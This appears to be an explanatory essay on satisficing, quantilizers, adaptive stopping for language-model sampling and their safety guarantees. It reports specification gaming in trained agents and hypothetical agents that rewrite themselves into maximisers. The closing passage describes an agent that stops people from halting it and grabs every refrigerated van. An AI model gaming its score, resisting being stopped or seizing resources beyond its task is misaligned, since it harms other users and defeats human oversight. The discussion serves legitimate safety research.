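If the system picks 67 of the 1,000 designs at random, without evaluating any, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is in the true top 67. This is of limited use to a hospital that needs one plan, because each design picked has only a 6.7 per cent chance of being in the top 67. Someone must still examine the shortlist.

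Even a rough score helps a great deal in choosing a good design. Ho, Zhao and Jia describe a spreadsheet demonstration with 200 designs, numbered from 1 for the best to 200 for the worst. The user adds a random error to each number and sorts the designs by the sum. If the errors range from 0 to 100, a calculation shows that the first 12 designs on the sorted list include about five of the true top 12 on average, and the first design is in the true top 12 nearly nine times in ten. If the errors range from 0 to 10,000, the first 12 include fewer than one of the true top 12 on average, and the first design is in the true top 12 about one time in seven.

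Lau and Ho also tested a very crude score. They took a function that rises overall but ripples 500 times, and replaced it with a straight line that captured only the rise. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with new random designs. Shortlists of the size their method recommends generally contained the required number of good designs more than 95 per cent of the time.

These calculations require the errors to be independent and to follow the same distribution for every design. Missing information about refrigeration would break that condition if cheap depots were the most likely to fail, because the errors would then be largest for some of the highest-scoring plans.

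A highly ranked design may also not be good enough. Lau and Ho point out that in a space of ten billion designs, one in the top 1 per cent can still be worse than 100 million others. If only a handful of designs work, a design in the top 1 per cent probably won't be one of them. They recommend using ordinal optimisation to narrow a search before applying slower methods.

### A model of choice by sampling

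Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use random sampling as a general model of choice with limited resources. The agent draws candidates from a base distribution that reflects what it already knows about good options. It accepts a candidate of utility U with probability

e<sup>α(U − U*)</sup>

where U* is the aspiration level, usually the highest utility possible, and α sets how demanding the agent is. At α = 0 it accepts the first candidate. With U* = 1 and α = 10, it accepts a candidate worth 0.9 about 37 per cent of the time and one worth 0.5 less than 1 per cent of the time.

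Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The benefit of being more demanding diminished quickly. For utilities distributed this way, raising α from 10 to 20 doubles the average search from about 19 candidates to 39, but raises the average utility only from 0.89 to 0.95. The figures would be the same for a billion options with the same proportions of good and bad ones.

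This kind of search also lets many computers test different plans at once, because the system can judge each plan separately. Searching in random order prevents anyone from exploiting a predictable order, as a carrier might by placing its worst plans where the system will look first.

The random acceptance in this model represents the agent's limited resources. A *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, instead uses randomness to limit the harm from a misleading score.

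### Learning what is good enough by trying it

Sometimes the system can find out how good a carrier is only by using it, so every test is also a real delivery. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward only from the arm it chose. Its *regret* is how much less total reward it gets than it would have by always choosing the best arm.

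Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, propose that an agent look for an option, or "arm", that is nearly as good as the best but much easier to find. In their simplest example, each of K arms has a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After t tries, the chance of having found the best arm is at most t/K. But an agent that settles for the first arm worth at least 1 − ε needs only about 1/ε tries on average, regardless of K. For ε = 0.05, that is about 20 tries.

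Thompson sampling, a popular method, does badly on this problem. It chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the results so far. When there are unlimited arms, a better one always exists, so the method never uses the same arm twice.

To compare the two approaches, Russo and Van Roy give later losses less weight, multiplying a loss t periods in the future by γ<sup>t</sup>. As the number of arms grows without limit, the expected regret of Thompson sampling approaches 1/(2(1 − γ)), while that of the satisficing version is at most 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, Thompson sampling's expected regret approaches 50, and the satisficing version's is at most 10.

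The smaller figure comes from balancing the cost of searching against the cost of settling:

1. The agent searches for about 1/ε tries and loses about one half on each, for a total of 1/(2ε).
2. The arm it settles on falls short of the best by ε/2 on average in every later period. With discounting, all those periods together count as at most 1/(1 − γ) periods, so the total loss is at most ε/(2(1 − γ)).
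3. The sum of the two losses is smallest when ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, this gives ε = 0.1, so the agent should accept any arm worth 0.9 or more. An agent that gives future rewards more weight should set a higher standard, because it would benefit from a better arm for longer.

Russo and Van Roy explain the advantage in terms of information. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits, and more arms require more bits, but identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes about 5.7 bits even with unlimited arms.

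One successful delivery doesn't prove that a carrier is reliable. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, study choices where an option's reward varies from one use to the next. They define eight objectives by combining three distinctions: whether the threshold applies to an option's average reward or to the reward on each occasion, whether the agent wants to clear the threshold or do as well as possible, and whether it requires certainty or accepts a set level of confidence, such as 95 per cent. The agent explores indefinitely under some of these objectives but only a finite number of times under others.

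The hospital should care about each delivery, because a carrier whose loads average 5°C may freeze one and overheat the next. Greater precision also requires many more deliveries. Reverdy and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the number of trials needed to find an arm within ε of the best grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many trials.

They assume that at least one arm meets the threshold, since otherwise the agent can never be satisfied. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine what happens when none does. Under their rule, the agent gives each arm the value

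ρ × (r − S)

where ρ is the share of past trials that used the arm, r is its average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. The agent then chooses the arm with the highest value. If an arm beats S, its value is positive and grows with use, so the agent tends to stay with it. If every arm falls short, all the values are negative, and arms that the agent has rarely used have values close to zero. The agent therefore keeps returning to arms it has neglected.

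Suppose one carrier delivers usable medicine 70 per cent of the time, another 40 per cent of the time, and S is 100 per cent. Once the averages stabilise, the values are −0.3ρ for the first carrier and −0.6ρ for the second. The agent keeps these values about equal by giving two-thirds of deliveries to the better carrier and one-third to the worse one, so it never stops using the worse one. With S at 55 per cent, the better carrier's value is positive, and the agent settles on that carrier.

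In 1,000 simulations with eight arms and an unattainable aspiration level of 1.0, regret grew in proportion to the number of trials. When the agent lowered its level in response to the rewards it saw, it had less regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method. However, the proof that regret stays finite applies to a fixed level between the average rewards of the two best arms, so it does not cover a changing level. And if the best carrier spoils 30 per cent of its medicine loads, lowering the standard does not reduce that loss.

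### When another draw costs more than it adds

A rule that stops at the first acceptable plan needs a standard for what is acceptable. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to derive one from the cost of searching. In his *Pandora's box* problem, each box costs something to open and contains a random reward from a known distribution. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and keeps the best reward found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes the version with an endless supply of identical boxes, which suits a system that draws from a single base distribution.

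Suppose each draw costs c and the best reward so far is z. A new reward v improves on it by v − z if v is larger, and by nothing otherwise. Another draw is worthwhile if the expected improvement exceeds c. The stopping threshold τ is the reward at which they are equal:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a draw exceeds τ with probability 1 − τ, and when it does, the average excess is (1 − τ)/2, so the expected improvement is (1 − τ)²/2. If each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, setting the expected improvement equal to 0.02 gives τ = 0.8, so the system stops at the first reward of at least 0.8.

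The system only needs to look one draw ahead. While its best reward is below 0.8, the next draw is worthwhile even if the system stops straight afterwards. Once its best reward reaches 0.8, the next draw has no expected net gain. The best reward can't fall, so this remains true of every later draw.

On average, the search takes five draws and ends with a reward of 0.90. Subtracting 0.10 for the draws leaves 0.80. A system that had to fix the number of draws in advance would do best with six, which would leave about 0.74. The search does better because it can stop early after a good draw.

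Weitzman's full rule also covers boxes of different kinds. The searcher calculates a threshold for each box, opens the box with the highest threshold first, and stops when the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining threshold. Suppose one extra box costs 0.01 to open and contains a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its threshold is 0.9, so the searcher should open it before the uniform boxes, even though its average reward is only 0.1 and theirs is 0.5. Opening it costs little, and finding the reward would end the search.

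Further searching may stop being worthwhile before the system has found an acceptable response. If a plan is usable only at a reward of 0.9 or more, the system still accepts any plan with a reward of at least 0.8, and half of the plans it accepts will be unusable. The hospital can fix this by changing the reward to B for an acceptable plan and zero for any other. The system then keeps drawing until it finds an acceptable plan, as long as the expected cost of finding one is less than B. If one plan in twenty is acceptable, that expected cost is the cost of 20 draws.

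### Adaptive stopping for language models

Developers already use *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The scores come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers usually fix N in advance, so an easy prompt gets as many responses as a difficult one.

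Kalayci and colleagues treat each response as a box in Weitzman's search problem. Weitzman's threshold depends on the distribution of scores, which is unknown for a new prompt, so their system estimates the threshold during the search. It fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the transformed scores, makes an optimistic estimate of the threshold, and stops when the best score so far reaches that estimate. Using an optimistic estimate reduces the risk of stopping too soon when the first few responses are poor.

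Scores also differ in scale from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues therefore set a benchmark κ for each prompt, the score that only 1 per cent of the model's responses would exceed. They convert a score v into an acceptance rate, meant to approximate the probability that a user would accept the response:

2e<sup>v</sup> / (e<sup>v</sup> + e<sup>κ</sup>), with a maximum of 1

A response one point below the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 54 per cent.

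The tests of the adaptive method used 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. The baseline was best-of-N, with N set to reach the same average acceptance rate. For target rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer responses than the baseline, with the largest reductions at the highest targets. In another test, both methods used the same average number of responses, and the adaptive method's best response won more than 54 per cent of the comparisons at most cost settings.

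But the benchmark is relative, so some responses will meet it even if the model always answers the prompt wrongly. The test also used the same reward models to determine which responses were better, so it measures how efficiently the method finds high-scoring responses but not whether people would accept them.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach. The system starts with three responses, assumes their scores follow a normal distribution, and updates its estimates of the mean and spread with each new score. It stops when the expected gain from continuing no longer exceeds a chosen threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of responses, set at 32 in the main tests.

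They tested BEACON on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME24 and AMC23) and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses to instructions with those of GPT-4. The main baseline was best-of-32. With one of the two reward models, the average results on mathematics were:

| Language model | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average responses, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
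| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

Wan and colleagues describe the saving as up to 80 per cent, but it ranged from about 50 to 88 per cent across both kinds of task and both reward models. Accuracy or win rate was lower than with best-of-32 in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though never by more than 2.5 percentage points. Methods that stopped without a reward model, for example when enough answers agreed, often used even fewer responses but were less accurate on mathematics.

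Drawing responses one at a time can be slow, which matters when a hospital is waiting for an answer. In a test with the LLaMA model, drawing responses in batches of eight made BEACON almost three times as fast but raised the average number drawn from 15.8 to 19.4.

These are large savings in computing, but they don't guarantee an acceptable answer. The LLaMA model got about two-thirds of the mathematics problems wrong with either method. BEACON may also stop when all the responses are about equally poor, because another draw is unlikely to be much better. Stopping then is sensible if the aim is to balance quality against the computing used, but a hospital needs to know that the search has failed.

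### What each guarantee assumes

The methods promise different things, and each depends on conditions that may not hold:

| Method | What it promises | Conditions, besides a correct test or score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of random draws | An acceptable plan among the draws, with a stated probability | Independent draws, and an acceptable share at least as large as assumed |
| Ordinal optimisation | Enough top-ranked designs on a shortlist, with a stated probability | Uniform sampling, independent errors with the same distribution, and a high rank that is good enough |
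| Ortega and colleagues' model | A trade-off between utility and effort that doesn't depend on the number of options | A base distribution that gives good options enough weight |
| Satisficing Thompson sampling | A limit on discounted regret | A suitable prior, arms that do not change, and time to learn by trial |
| Weitzman's rule | The highest expected reward after search costs | A known reward distribution, independent draws, and rewards and costs on one scale |
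| Kalayci and colleagues' method | Nearly the same net reward as Weitzman's rule, in theory | A known family of reward distributions, and confidence limits that hold |
| BEACON | The highest expected score after search costs | Independent samples with normally distributed scores |

Some of these conditions matter more in practice than others. Wan and colleagues argue that BEACON can tolerate moderate departures from a normal distribution, partly because it replaces extremely low scores when it updates its estimates. It is much more serious if the share of acceptable responses is a thousand times smaller than expected, because the system needs about a thousand times as many draws.

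The most important condition is that the test or score is correct. If the hospital's test omits refrigeration, as its proxy score does, 59 draws can give the hospital a 95 per cent chance of finding a plan that passes, but the medicine may still spoil. The system can check some of the other conditions from its own draws, for instance by counting near-duplicates or plotting the scores. It can't discover from those draws that the test omits refrigeration, and drawing more wouldn't help because it would apply the same test to them.

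## The case that aiming for enough is safer than aiming for the best

When a score leaves out refrigeration, searching harder can make the result worse. Suppose 100 of the million delivery plans go through a depot that has switched off its cold store to save money, and its low prices give these plans the 100 highest proxy scores. The medicine arrives on time and looks normal, so patients receive it before anyone notices that it has spoiled. A system that picks a plan at random would choose one of these 100 once in 10,000 times, while one that scores all million plans and takes the best would do so every time.

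Supporters of limited optimisation think this pattern is common. A score that omits something important can still be a fair guide to ordinary options, but the options at the very top may rank there because of the omission. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists examples from machine learning. An agent trained to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, got its highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and then fell over. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective but does badly by the designer's standards.

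Random noise in the score doesn't cause this problem. If the errors are independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, about half of the winning plan's lead over the average plan reflects true quality. Choosing the plan with the highest score would still improve the delivery, though by less than the score suggests. Maximising becomes dangerous when the errors are largest among the highest-scoring options, as they are with the cheap depot.

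### How a quantilizer limits the damage

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution of options, such as the plans that the hospital's own staff might make, weighted by how likely they are to make each one.
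2. Rank the options by proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, measured by probability instead of by number of options.
4. Pick at random from that fraction, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With four plans and q at 20 per cent, this gives:

| Plan | Score | Chance that staff would choose it | Chance that the quantilizer chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 95 | 10% | 50% |
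| J | 88 | 20% | 50% |
| K | 80 | 30% | 0% |
| L | 60 | 40% | 0% |

The top fifth of the distribution contains all of plan H's 10 per cent and half of plan J's 20 per cent, so the quantilizer chooses each plan half the time. With q at 100 per cent, it would copy the staff, and as q approaches zero, it would always choose plan H.

Plan H became five times as likely, and five is the most that any plan's probability can rise when q is one fifth. In general, if D(a) is the base probability of option a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

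Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which the system doesn't know and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected harm. So the quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the people it imitates. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, puts the limit at 10 times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent and 100 times for one that picks from the top 1 per cent. If the staff's plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a 1 per cent quantilizer's plans have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

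The system gets this protection without any information about the harm. Nobody has to tell it about refrigeration, or even know that refrigeration matters.

No other rule can guarantee less expected harm than a quantilizer for the same average score. Suppose the hidden harm averages k over the base distribution, and a rule makes one option m times as likely as it is in that distribution. In the worst case, all the harm lies in that option, so the rule's expected harm is m × k. A designer who wants to keep expected harm below a given level must therefore limit m for every option. Making the best-scoring options as likely as that limit allows gives the highest average score, and this is what a quantilizer does.

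### Best-of-N and ordinary satisficing

The same reasoning applies to best-of-N sampling. A system can return only an option it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given option at least once in N draws is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 sampling can therefore increase expected harm at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a 1 per cent quantilizer.

The quantilizer gets better scores for the same limit, because its choices are on average in the top 0.5 per cent of the distribution, while the best of 100 draws is on average in about the top 1 per cent. The quantilizer also doesn't have to rank all million plans. If the hospital's system draws 1,800 plans in its hour and picks one at random from the best 18, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Picking the best of the 1,800 takes the same time but raises that limit to 1,800.

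If every plan has the same base probability, the chances of choosing one of the 100 plans with no cold storage are:

| Rule | Chance of spoiled medicine from the cheap depot |
|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.01% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1% |
| Best of 1,800 draws | 16% |
| Random choice from the top 0.01% | 100% |
| Best of all million plans | 100% |

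Simon's satisficing gives the same kind of protection if the system searches at random and stops at the first plan that passes. Each passing plan then becomes more likely by a factor of one divided by the share of plans that pass, so setting a higher aspiration level for the proxy score weakens the guarantee. If one plan in twenty passes, the factor is 20. If the hospital sets the level so high that only one plan in 10,000 passes, the factor is 10,000, and in this example every passing plan uses the depot without refrigeration.

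### When the guarantee holds

Carey works out what the guarantee requires by splitting an option's true value into two parts, the proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. He assumes that the hidden part costs the base distribution no more than k on average. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will usually follow it when demonstrating the task. If the hidden part can only do harm, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

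(average score of the options it picks) − k/q

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5. Copying the staff guarantees 50 − 0.5 = 49.5. A 10 per cent quantilizer picks options that average 95 and guarantees 95 − 5 = 90, the highest guarantee for any q. A 1 per cent quantilizer picks options that average 99.5 but guarantees only 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, the same as copying. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on k, which measures harm that the score leaves out. The hospital could estimate k from past complaints and spoiled loads, but the estimate would miss any harm that nobody noticed.

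The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also do good. Suppose half the staff's plans include a nurse who checks the boxes on arrival, which adds 100 points, and the other half go through a bad depot, which subtracts 100. The score ignores both effects. The hidden part averages zero, so the staff's plans look harmless overall. If the plans using the bad depot have the higher scores, a 50 per cent quantilizer picks only those and loses 100 points every time.

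Carey shows that if there is no limit to the hidden good or the hidden harm, copying the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the harm has a limit and the good has none, either copying or maximising has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The case for quantilizers therefore assumes that the score exaggerates how good an option is and rarely understates it by much. This seems plausible for deliveries, where many things can ruin a load and few can make it much better than planned.

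Carey also warns against combining imitation and maximisation in a single weighted score. When the options are continuous, any single option has a base probability of zero, so a method that settles on one can do unlimited harm.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that he had deliberately made misleading:

| Task | True aim | Proxy score | What the maximising agent did |
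|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | In-game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned from 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. For each value of q, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy score.

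The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents by the true measure on all three tasks, but they did not reliably beat plain imitation. In Hopper the 1 per cent quantilizer did much better than the imitator, while quantilizers with larger values of q did barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because its hidden part could only do harm.

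These results support avoiding the maximum, but they give much weaker support for optimising a little over not optimising at all. One difficulty is that a quantilizer trained on only the top fraction of examples has fewer to learn from. The top tenth of the pinball recordings is only 38 games, and a network trained on so few may imitate them badly. Carey points out that his quantilizers only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

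### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores, but Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues argue that many tasks don't call for as much as possible of anything. A ward that needs seven boxes of medicine by evening doesn't want 70, because the extra boxes would expire. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose task is to bring the expected total of some quantity to a target, or into a target range.

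If one carrier brings 4 boxes and another brings 10, the agent can meet a target of 7 by choosing between them with a coin toss. In general, it chooses the higher option with probability

p = (target − lower total) / (higher total − lower total)

which here is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5.

When a task takes several steps, the agent has to revise its target as events unfold. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each situation. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a bad morning, after which the agent can end with 0 to 8 boxes, or a good one, after which it can end with 4 to 12. Before the agent knows which it will get, its range is the average of the two, 2 to 10, and a target of 7 lies five-eighths of the way along it. Once it knows, it sets its new target five-eighths of the way along the actual range, which is 5 boxes after a bad morning or 9 after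 a good one. These average 7, so the expected total stays on target however many steps follow.

Dima and colleagues extend this to several quantities. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The acceptable totals now form a region instead of a range. The agent finds a few reference strategies whose expected results surround a point in that region. For two quantities it needs three strategies, whose expected results form a triangle. At each step the agent shifts its target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to keep it reachable. If the model of the environment is correct and the original target is reachable, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall within that target. The planning work at each step grows only polynomially with the number of quantities.

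The guarantee covers the average, so a ward that needs seven boxes may get four today and ten tomorrow. Such a guarantee would be useless for temperature, because every load matters. Dima and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent can prefer actions that keep the variation in the total small. It can also count events instead of quantities. If a delivery counts as 1 when it is on time and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability that it is on time. The hospital can then ask for at least a 95 per cent chance that a delivery is on time and at most a 1 per cent chance that it is spoiled. This comes close to what the hospital means by a good enough plan, provided that the model includes spoilage.

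### Learning to hit a target

Planning this way requires a model that gives the probability of every outcome. In 2023 Heitzig's group tried to do without such a model by adapting Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect from each action in each situation.

They began with an agent that aimed at every step for a fixed point between the worst and best available actions, where 0 meant always taking the worst and 1 meant always taking the best. On a bandit problem, the total reward rose in proportion to this setting, so a designer could choose the setting for a desired total. In a simple boat-racing game, the relationship was closer to quadratic. In a small example they constructed, a setting of λ produced a total of 20λ², so an agent set to 0.5 collected 5 instead of the 10 that a proportional relationship would give. A designer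 who doesn't know the relationship in advance can't tell what an agent with a given setting will do.

The group then gave the agent a target for the whole task and had it rescale the target at each step, much as in the planning method. This worked badly because the agent underestimated future reward early in training. To make up the apparent shortfall, it took the most rewarding actions first and overshot the target. With more training, it learned to avoid reward near the end of each round to bring the average back down. A delivery system like this would order far too many boxes in the morning and turn vans away in the afternoon. Subtracting the reward already received from the target gave steadier results.

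Another version learned the upper and lower limits separately. After a million training steps, rescaling did as well as simple subtraction on the bandit problem and the boat race, but the agent still did poorly in a small grid world where it had to find an exit.

The failures have a common cause. A maximising agent can choose the best action even if all its estimates are too low, as long as they are in the right order. An agent that aims for a total of 7 also needs the sizes of its estimates to be right, and sizes are much harder to learn than order, a fact that ordinal optimisation relies on. Aiming for enough can therefore require more accurate knowledge than aiming for the best. After these experiments the group turned to planning with a known model.

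### Thresholds for language-model responses

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with a method called SITAlign. Developers often want responses to meet several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and commonly combine the scores for each goal into a weighted sum. SITAlign instead maximises one score while requiring each of the others to reach a threshold.

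A preliminary test suggested that beyond a certain point a higher harmlessness score adds little. The researchers had the language model Zephyr-7B-β write 20 responses to each test prompt, and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged more than 90 per cent of the responses that scored −12 or above to be harmless, so the researchers treated −12 as a reasonable threshold.

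SITAlign works while the model is writing, and does not require retraining it. For each new token, meaning a word or part of a word, it does the following:

1. Take ten likely candidates from the model.
2. Estimate how the finished response would score on each measure if it continued from each candidate.
3. Give each secondary measure a weight that depends on how hard its threshold is to meet. If the threshold is already met with room to spare, the weight is zero.
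4. Raise the probability of candidates that do well on the weighted total, and draw one.

The third step is what distinguishes SITAlign from a fixed weighted sum, which keeps pushing for more harmlessness however harmless the response already is.

The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, which uses such a sum, on three pairs of aims: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of a summary with its faithfulness to the original. GPT-4 compared each response with one from a baseline model, and each method's score was the percentage of comparisons it won or tied. SITAlign's threshold was a score of 50 per cent on the secondary aim. In all three tests it met that threshold and beat MOD on the primary aim. Its helpfulness score was 22.3 per cent higher than MOD's in the test with harmlessness and about 10 per cent higher in the test with humour. MOD scored higher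 on the secondary aims. Raising SITAlign's threshold made responses less helpful, and beyond a certain level harmlessness barely improved.

This is good evidence that a threshold can avoid wasting effort on a measure that is already satisfactory, but weak evidence for safety. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it can still exploit a flaw in the helpfulness score. The threshold also applies to an average over possible continuations, so an individual response can fall below it. GPT-4 judged some responses harmful even though they scored above −12. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation of flawed scores.

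Its theory limits how far responses can drift from a reference model's, but only by limiting the average logarithm of the factor by which responses become more likely. That limit grows with the length of the response. A quantilizer limits the factor itself for every option, which protects much better against rare disasters.

### Could a satisficer turn into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) challenges the idea that a satisficing agent would remain one. He considers an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility and can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the agent can expect at least as much utility if it turns itself into a maximiser. If rewriting itself is easy and the original task is complicated, becoming a maximiser is the simplest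 way to meet the target.

A reader, BruceyB, gave an example. Sally is content with an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9 or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and so expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

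The example depends on Sally judging one move at a time. If she judged whole strategies, she would decide in advance to refuse the 9 and would have no need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such an agent behaves like a maximiser in these situations. Other readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to stay the same either, because becoming a maximiser also meets the target.

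Much of this depends on setting the target for expected utility. An agent with that target would accept a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward, because the average is high enough. Simon's original procedure would reject the gamble, because it requires every outcome on the list to be satisfactory. A hospital system that follows this procedure would also reject building a maximiser if its list of outcomes included the damage a maximiser might do.

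MIRI replies that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. The base distribution limits how often a quantilizer will turn itself into a maximiser or build one. If the hospital's staff would respond to a delivery problem by building a maximiser once in a billion times, a 1 per cent quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million times. An agent that aims for a total of exactly 7 is protected in a different way, because a maximiser would overshoot that total.

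### Too many ways to meet a target

Armstrong later argued that satisficers have a deeper problem, which is that their definition doesn't determine what they will do. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might press the button and stop. It could also turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button along the way, or write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction before pressing it. All of these meet the target. The definition doesn't require a satisficer to do only the minimum necessary, though people imagine that it will.

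This criticism of the bare definition is fair, but specifying how the agent searches answers it. An agent that draws plans at random from a known distribution and takes the first one that meets the target has well-defined behaviour, and its expected harm has a limit. Dima and colleagues treat the definition's openness as an advantage, because it lets a designer make the agent prefer cautious actions. In both approaches, the protection comes from the search method or the preference for caution rather than from the target.

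### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with less to say?

Another critic claims that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can describe its strategy in only a few bits. In a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random, about one in a million is in the top millionth, so the first such strategy probably appears within the first few million entries, and about 20 bits are enough to give its number. An optimiser limited to slightly more than 20 bits can therefore do at least as well as a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth. A similar argument works in the other direction. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic regards quantilizers as a failure too.

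The argument shows that the two agents get similar scores, but not that they do similar harm. An optimiser with a 20-bit limit picks the highest-scoring strategy it can describe, so if that strategy uses the depot without refrigeration, the optimiser will choose it every time. A quantilizer spreads its choices and can't raise the probability of that strategy by more than a factor of 1/q.

The objection does hold for some base distributions. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, short programs are relatively common, and a short program might be enough to start a powerful optimiser. Picking from the top millionth of such programs could be very dangerous. A quantilizer is safe only if dangerous strategies are rare in its base distribution, no matter how short their descriptions are.

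### Where a safe base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative, so it can be worthless. In the hospital example, 95 per cent of all possible plans fail. Multiplying that by 100 gives a limit of 9,500 per cent, which rules out nothing. But if experienced staff make plans that fail one time in a thousand, a 10 per cent quantilizer that imitates them fails at most 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the people or systems being imitated already give an acceptable response nearly every time. A quantilizer is best suited to improving on work that is already decent while keeping rare disasters rare.

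MIRI acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also do badly in repeated games, though *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm.

Even with a good base distribution, the system mostly picks mediocre plans if q is too large. If q is too small, only the harmful plans at the top may be left, as in the hospital example when q is 0.01 per cent. If the only way to get a high score is to do harm, no value of q will help, and the hospital needs a different score.

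A base distribution could come from recordings of human decisions, or perhaps from a language model trained on human writing. Both cover familiar situations best. If tonight's failure is unlike anything staff have dealt with, nobody knows how often their usual plans would cause harm, so the system has no reliable figure to multiply.

### Modest goals and extreme means

A further objection is that limiting an agent's goal does not limit what it will do to reach that goal. An agent built to make only a few trillion paperclips may still calculate that people will try to stop it, and that preventing them is the surest way to finish. The hospital's system, whose goal is one delivery by noon, could raise its chance of success by booking every refrigerated van in the city, leaving other hospitals without any.

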